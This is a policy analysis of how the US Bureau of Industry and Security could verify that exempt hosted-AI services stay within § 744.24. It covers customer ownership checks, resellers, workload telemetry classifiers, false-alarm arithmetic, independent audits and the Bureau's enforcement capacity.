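The amended clause still excludes some services that pose little danger, such as hosting a speech model that a Chinese-owned carmaker trained itself for use in cars. The carmaker would probably need far fewer than 758 H200s, though, so its provider could serve it below the threshold.

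The clause is weakest against customers that hide what they are. A developer could order the endpoint through a company with no visible connection to it. A buyer that collects outputs for training can describe itself as a software firm, and its requests may look like a software firm's. Stricter wording would do little about either, because detecting them depends on what the provider finds out about its customers. BIS could reduce the damage by setting a volume above which a customer's use counts until the provider has established who owns the company and what it does. Small customers could then sign up as they do now, and the provider would concentrate its checks on the few accounts large enough to matter under § 744.24.

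## Verifying that an exempt service stays exempt

A provider that relies on an exemption needs to show who each customer is, who ultimately owns it, what type of service it gets, how much it uses, and that it isn't using the service for a forbidden purpose. The provider runs the software and sends the bills, so it already has most of the evidence about service type and volume. It depends on customers and public registers for evidence of ownership. Evidence of purpose is the hardest to get, because a customer may take the service's output and do the forbidden work on its own computers.

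| What the provider must show | Main records | What an auditor can test | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ultimate owner | Company documents, ownership chart, dates of checks | Trace a sample of owners without using the provider's file | Payers, logins or volumes that don't fit the declared company |
| Type of service | Log of every model and program loaded onto the chips | Compare randomly chosen chips with the log | A model or program missing from the provider's catalogue |
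| Volume | Tokens, fine-tuning jobs and chip-hours for each customer | Add up all customers and compare the total with the site's capacity | Chip-hours that nobody can explain |
| No forbidden use | Alerts, reviewers' decisions, closed accounts | Review a sample of accounts, with and without alerts | Groups of accounts sending similar requests; reports from victims |

### Customers and their owners

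Under BIS's general know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, exporters must look for red flags, which are signs that a buyer may not be what it claims. If there are none, exporters can normally rely on what the customer tells them. This works poorly for a hosted model, because a provider that collects only an email address and a card number will seldom see a red flag. An exemption therefore needs to expressly require providers to question their customers.

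For chip sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats it as a red flag if a cloud company that rents out computing power cannot affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. BIS could require a similar statement from providers of exempt services, but theirs would identify any Chinese-owned customers.

If BIS required full ownership checks only above a certain volume, as suggested earlier, it could set the threshold at a billion output tokens a month. Generating that many tokens takes about a third of one chip at the rate DeepSeek reported for its whole service. Below the threshold, the provider would check the customer's payment card and country and screen its name against the government's lists of restricted parties. Above it, the customer would supply its registration documents and identify its headquarters, ultimate parent, main shareholders and line of business.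 The provider would compare these with independent registers, record who approved the account and why, and repeat the check every year or when the ownership changed. It would also have to combine the usage of accounts that share a payer, an address or a network connection, because one customer could otherwise appear to be many small ones.

These checks fail if the documents are false or the real owner is hidden. Tan lists shell companies and masked internet addresses among the obstacles to identifying Chinese renters. Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS says in ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024) that a customer that can afford to train a leading model can also afford false papers and shell companies. The sign of a failed check is often a mismatch between the customer's stated business and its use of the service. For example, a design firm with five employees may use as many tokens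 as a company with thousands of programmers, or its staff may log in from a city where the firm says it has no office.

Ownership data are also incomplete. BIS has warned of opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate data in some jurisdictions (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The U.S. Treasury Department's financial crimes agency permanently exempted American businesses from disclosing their true owners, which removes a database that banks had hoped to use (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). A Chinese-owned company that buys through an American subsidiary will therefore be harder to trace.

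Providers may soon also have to check whether customers are owned by companies on certain restricted-party lists. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the restrictions on those companies to businesses they own at least half of, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reads the rule as requiring ownership tracing for cloud services too. It found no commercial screening tool that could add up stakes held by companies on different lists, and warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid collecting some of the data.

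If a large customer's owner remains unknown, its use could count towards the threshold, as suggested earlier. The provider could then keep the customer as long as the total stayed low enough, and would have a reason to press for better documents.

### Resellers

A reseller can attach a unique, fixed code to each user's requests. The provider can then measure each user's volume without learning their name, and ask for documents once that volume passes the threshold for full checks.

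Many resellers will not want to give a list of their best customers to a provider that could sell to those customers directly. They could instead give the documents to an independent auditor, who would confirm each customer's owners and tell the provider only which customer codes belong to Chinese-owned companies. The auditor would also need a contractual right to inspect the reseller's files and contact some users.

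This arrangement fails if the reseller puts many users under one code or gives one user many codes. Round-the-clock activity in several languages under one code suggests that many users share it. If dozens of codes start and stop together, that suggests they belong to a single user. If the reseller cannot explain such a pattern, the provider should treat all of the reseller's traffic as coming from one customer of unknown ownership.

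### The type of service

The conditions in the illustrative clause depend on which programs run on the controlled chips, whose model they run, and whether a customer can take the weights away. A provider can log these facts automatically. Each time the provider's system loads a model or program, it can calculate a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The log would contain the fingerprint, the chips, the time, the file's source and the customers allowed to use the file.

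An auditor could pick 100 chips at random, read the fingerprints of the files in their memory and compare them with the log and the public catalogue. The auditor should also open an ordinary account and try to load a program, supply a model or download the weights. Large customers may have negotiated rights that ordinary accounts lack, so the auditor also needs the largest customers' contracts and permission settings.

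Data traffic provides a further check on whether the weights have left the site. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 200 gigabytes, equal to roughly 50 billion tokens of text at four bytes per token. A transfer of that size would stand out in most customers' traffic, but it might not in the traffic of the whole Johor site, whose 20,000 chips could produce almost 2 trillion tokens a day at DeepSeek's rate. The provider therefore needs to keep traffic records for each customer.

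A provider can change a service in minutes, which weakens all these checks. An inspection in March is poor evidence about April unless the auditor has a continuous log it can trust. The provider could send the auditor a fingerprint of each day's log, so that the auditor could detect any later changes to it. The provider could still enter false information in the first place, so the random checks of chips remain necessary.

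### The volume

Providers already count tokens for billing. For verification, each record should also identify the ultimate owner, the model, the data centre and the type of service. The provider can estimate the number of operations from the token count, using the earlier figures of two operations per weight per token for inference and six for training. Under the clause's yearly limit of 10²¹ operations, a customer could fine-tune a 100-billion-weight model on about 1.7 billion tokens, counting a token each time it is used.

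Energy use would be a useful independent measure if providers could assign it to individual requests, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found no vendor that sells such monitoring. The survey rates the idea as speculative for governance, even though data centres have the necessary power meters.

An auditor can test the token counts by comparing the total across all customers with the site's capacity, but the comparison has to be precise. The 20,000 H200s in Johor supply 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a cluster of 758 uses only 3.8% of them. The number of tokens a chip produces varies by much more than that with the model and the length of requests, so an auditor relying on token totals could miss a cluster above the threshold.

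The records of the scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, are better suited to this. They should account for every chip-hour as exempt service, other service, maintenance or idle time. A gap of 500,000 chip-hours in a month's records is equivalent to 694 chips running continuously, or 11.0 million TPP. The auditor would have to find out what those chips were doing before accepting that the site was below the threshold.

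### What hardware and billing data reveal

Cloud companies can learn a good deal without reading anything a customer writes. Fist notes that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is probably not hosting an ordinary website. A company can tell whether a large training run was possible from the number of chips, how they are connected and how long the customer keeps them, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains, but it cannot tell from these whether the run happened.

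Researchers have tried to close that gap with classifiers, programs that learn to recognise types of work from measurements. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads from ten kinds of model. But the researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) adds that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. It also notes that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

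Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, at one-second intervals on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. The main physical reason it works is that training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, which is difficult to conceal. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier.

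These readings come through software on the machine, which is acceptable when a provider wants to monitor a customer, because the provider controls the machine. But a dishonest provider could report false numbers, so an auditor who distrusts the provider would need the chip to have protected hardware and produce signed readings.

An auditor can avoid relying on the provider's software by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one H200 with 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of measurement, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. When they disguised training, the detection rate for the hardest disguise was 48 to 88%, and an extra rule aimed at one feature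 of training raised it to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach closer to what an exemption needs. The operator declares what a chip does, the auditor records that work, and a monitor raises an alarm when the chip's supply current no longer matches the recording. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used one H200 GPU and a model with 168 million weights, hundreds of times smaller than commercial models.

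Kimpson also found that the monitor depends on the quality of the first recordings. If they leave out some permitted work, the monitor can raise constant alarms, from which the auditor can tell that something is wrong. If the recordings are corrupted, the monitor can miss hidden training while everything appears normal. Testing it on known training work exposes some of these undetected failures, but not all.

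None of this research covers everything the exemption depends on. A classifier could reveal that a site described as hosting a chatbot is training a model, but it could not show who owns the customer. It also could not show whether the model answering requests belongs to the provider or to a Chinese developer, because running either model is inference. Distillation would also go undetected, because it looks like ordinary inference on the provider's chips and the training happens somewhere else.

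Monitoring billing data or power use intrudes less on privacy than reading requests, but it still carries some risk. Billing data show how busy a company is and when it starts a large project. Fist doubts that a French AI laboratory would want an American competitor to track its training. Power sensors could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals. Their own classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the measurements, so an auditor may be able to reduce that risk by recording much less detail.

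### When somebody has to examine the prompts

Whether a customer complies with a ban on military, intelligence or distillation use depends on the purpose of its requests. Timing, volume and links between accounts give the provider hints, but similar requests can serve very different purposes. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests asking customers to declare their purpose and investigating uncertain cases. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved whether high-level data can reveal that an inference workload involves malicious cyber activity.

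The least intrusive way to examine content is an automatic filter that scans each request, keeps only an alert and deletes the rest on the normal schedule. A trained employee would then read the flagged requests, with names removed where possible, and record the decision. The reviewer may still see a claimant's medical history when opening an alert at the insurance company from the earlier example, or unreleased code when opening one at a software company.

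Protected areas of a processor could reduce the exposure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes using them to check properties of a workload without showing anyone the customer's code or data. A filter could run in such an area and release only its alerts, but people would still have to read some requests to check the alerts.

An auditor should look at a sample of alerts to see whether reviewers dismissed them too easily, and at a sample of large accounts without alerts to see what the filter missed. BIS does not need the text of either sample. A provider loses the exemption only for misuse it knows about, which gives it an incentive not to look. The exemption should therefore require providers to scan for misuse by the customers that receive full ownership checks. A customer whose contract forbids scanning would then fall outside the exemption.

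### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that classifies nearly every account correctly can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and a detector catches 95% of violators but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag 950 violators and 9,990 compliant accounts, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 flags would be correct.

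Now suppose the provider checks only the 2,000 largest accounts, and that 100 of the violators are among them.

| | All accounts | Large accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Violators among them | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 19 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 83% |
| Violators missed, out of all 1,000 | 50 | 905 |
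| Review time at half an hour per flag | 5,470 hours | 57 hours |

Flags become much more reliable because violators make up 5% of the large accounts but only 0.1% of all accounts. If violators were no more common among large accounts than overall, the 2,000 large accounts would include only two, and about 9% of flags would be right, as before, though the provider would still have saved work.

Checking only large accounts suits the volume-based purpose of § 744.24 better than it suits preventing cyberattacks, because large-scale distillers should be concentrated among heavy users, while hackers may need very little computing. It also requires the provider to combine related accounts first. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, and hardly any of those accounts would have looked large on its own.

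The same arithmetic applies to hardware classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari's test data contained more training than inference, so a flag was likely to be right. If 200 of the 20,000 chips in Johor were training, the same error rates would produce about 198 correct flags and 606 false ones. Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, applied to each chip, would mean about 54,500 a day across the site, though that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Large training runs occupy hundreds of chips at once, so an auditor could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only groups of them.

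### Audits and reports

Someone other than the provider should also review its records. A January 2026 BIS rule (Federal Register 2026) already sets standards of independence for the laboratories that test chips bound for China. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can withdraw its qualification at any time for any reason. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself.

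Those standards would suit auditors of managed services, but these auditors would also need continuous access to the logs and the right to arrive unannounced, because a service, unlike a chip's speed, can change the day after it is tested. The provider would presumably pay the auditor, as chip exporters do, which creates some pressure to be lenient. BIS could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and occasionally repeating an audit itself.

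BIS could ask for a report every six months that gave:

- the aggregate TPP of services that count towards the threshold, and how the provider calculated it;
- the largest Chinese-owned customers of exempt services, with their tokens and fine-tuning operations;
- changes in what customers can run, supply or download;
- the number of alerts, confirmed violations and closed accounts.

A provider that confirms a violation should report it without waiting for the next report. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have given providers 15 days to report a large training run, and a similar period seems reasonable here. The EAR also have a procedure for disclosing one's own violations, and using it can reduce the penalty. BIS mentioned that procedure in its May 2026 guidance, which Greenberg Traurig thinks may signal closer attention to enforcement.

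These duties could conflict with the limits on disclosing customer records that BSA and SIIA described in 2024. The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so the provider could require large customers, by contract, to consent to specified reports. Those customers would have less reason to refuse if the reports contained totals and owners but no prompts.

### Two precedents

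BIS's validated end user programme for data centres shows how the government could check a provider before exempting it. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the US government would review each applicant against detailed criteria. The rule included certification, record-keeping, reporting and review. An approved company could transfer chips within a country only to another of its own authorised sites. The rule did not cover data centres in D:5 countries.

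The programme also required the owner of the chips to apply, even if other companies owned the building, guarded it or used the computing power. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an owner that could not certify everything itself had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could demand written assurances from them. An exemption needs a similar rule where one company owns the chips in Johor and another runs the model, because the owner cannot see the service it would be certifying.

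BIS keeps some leverage after the chips have arrived because it can withdraw its approval. In August 2025 it withdrew validated end user status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, with 120 days' notice, although these were chipmaking plants under the older part of the programme.

The January 2026 policy for chip sales to China is more relevant because it concerns remote users. The exporter must obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer checks its customers and send it to BIS. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's permission, transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. These duties add to the ban, mentioned earlier, on giving prohibited users remote access to a model trained on the chips.

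In the detailed conditions, the list of remote users covers only users of infrastructure as a service. A Chinese buyer that used its H200s to sell answers from its own model would apparently not have to list the people querying it. At least in this rule, then, BIS already sets different reporting requirements for compute rental and hosted inference, though it bans certain users from both.

BIS says in the rule that it will routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But the rule sets no schedule for updating the list of users, and the exporter has to rely largely on what the buyer says. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the H200 policy to create enforcement challenges. An exemption could improve on that policy by requiring the company that runs the service to report regularly.

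Some existing conditions are not set out in public rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) writes that the Trump administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks through individual approvals and agreements with other governments. Officials can draw on that experience, but a provider cannot easily plan around terms that BIS negotiated with others.

### What BIS can enforce

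BIS is small for this work. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and $235 million for 2026. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees to handle tens of thousands of licence applications a year, investigations and rulemaking. That year, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that hardware controls alone already strain BIS's resources.

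An officer who visits a data centre can count the servers and compare serial numbers with shipping records. To find out whether a service is exempt, the officer would also have to understand schedulers, permission settings and model files. Few export officials have that training, and cloud companies pay much more to people who have it.

The number of staff BIS would need depends on what it tries to check. In 2024 it expected its customer-identification proposal to directly affect about 25 core providers. If each had two exempt sites and BIS sent three inspectors to each site for two weeks a year, the inspections would take 300 person-weeks, the work of six or seven people. The 25 outside specialists that the BIS STRENGTH Act would allow could easily cover this. But if BIS itself reviewed 10,940 flags a year from each provider, at half an hour per flag, it would need about 76 full-time reviewers,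 who would spend most of their time on innocent accounts.

BIS should therefore inspect providers' systems and leave the review of accounts to the providers and their auditors. Tan proposes a similar approach for rental, with compliance audits for customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing. BIS could start with the sites that have the most chips and the most use by Chinese-owned customers, then add a few at random so that smaller providers might also be inspected.

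Foreign providers are harder to check. Section 744.24 applies to their American chips, but American officials generally need the host government's consent to inspect a data centre in Indonesia or Malaysia, and local privacy law may stop the provider from handing over customer records. A French company with no offices in the United States is also harder to fine than Microsoft. BIS can refuse it more chips or put it on the Entity List. Those threats are serious for a company that wants to expand with Nvidia's chips, but less so for one that already has enough chips or plans to switch to Huawei's.

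BIS can deal with part of this problem before it grants an exemption. It could require providers to accept an approved auditor, keep the necessary records where BIS can inspect them, and obtain consent to inspections from their customers and host government.
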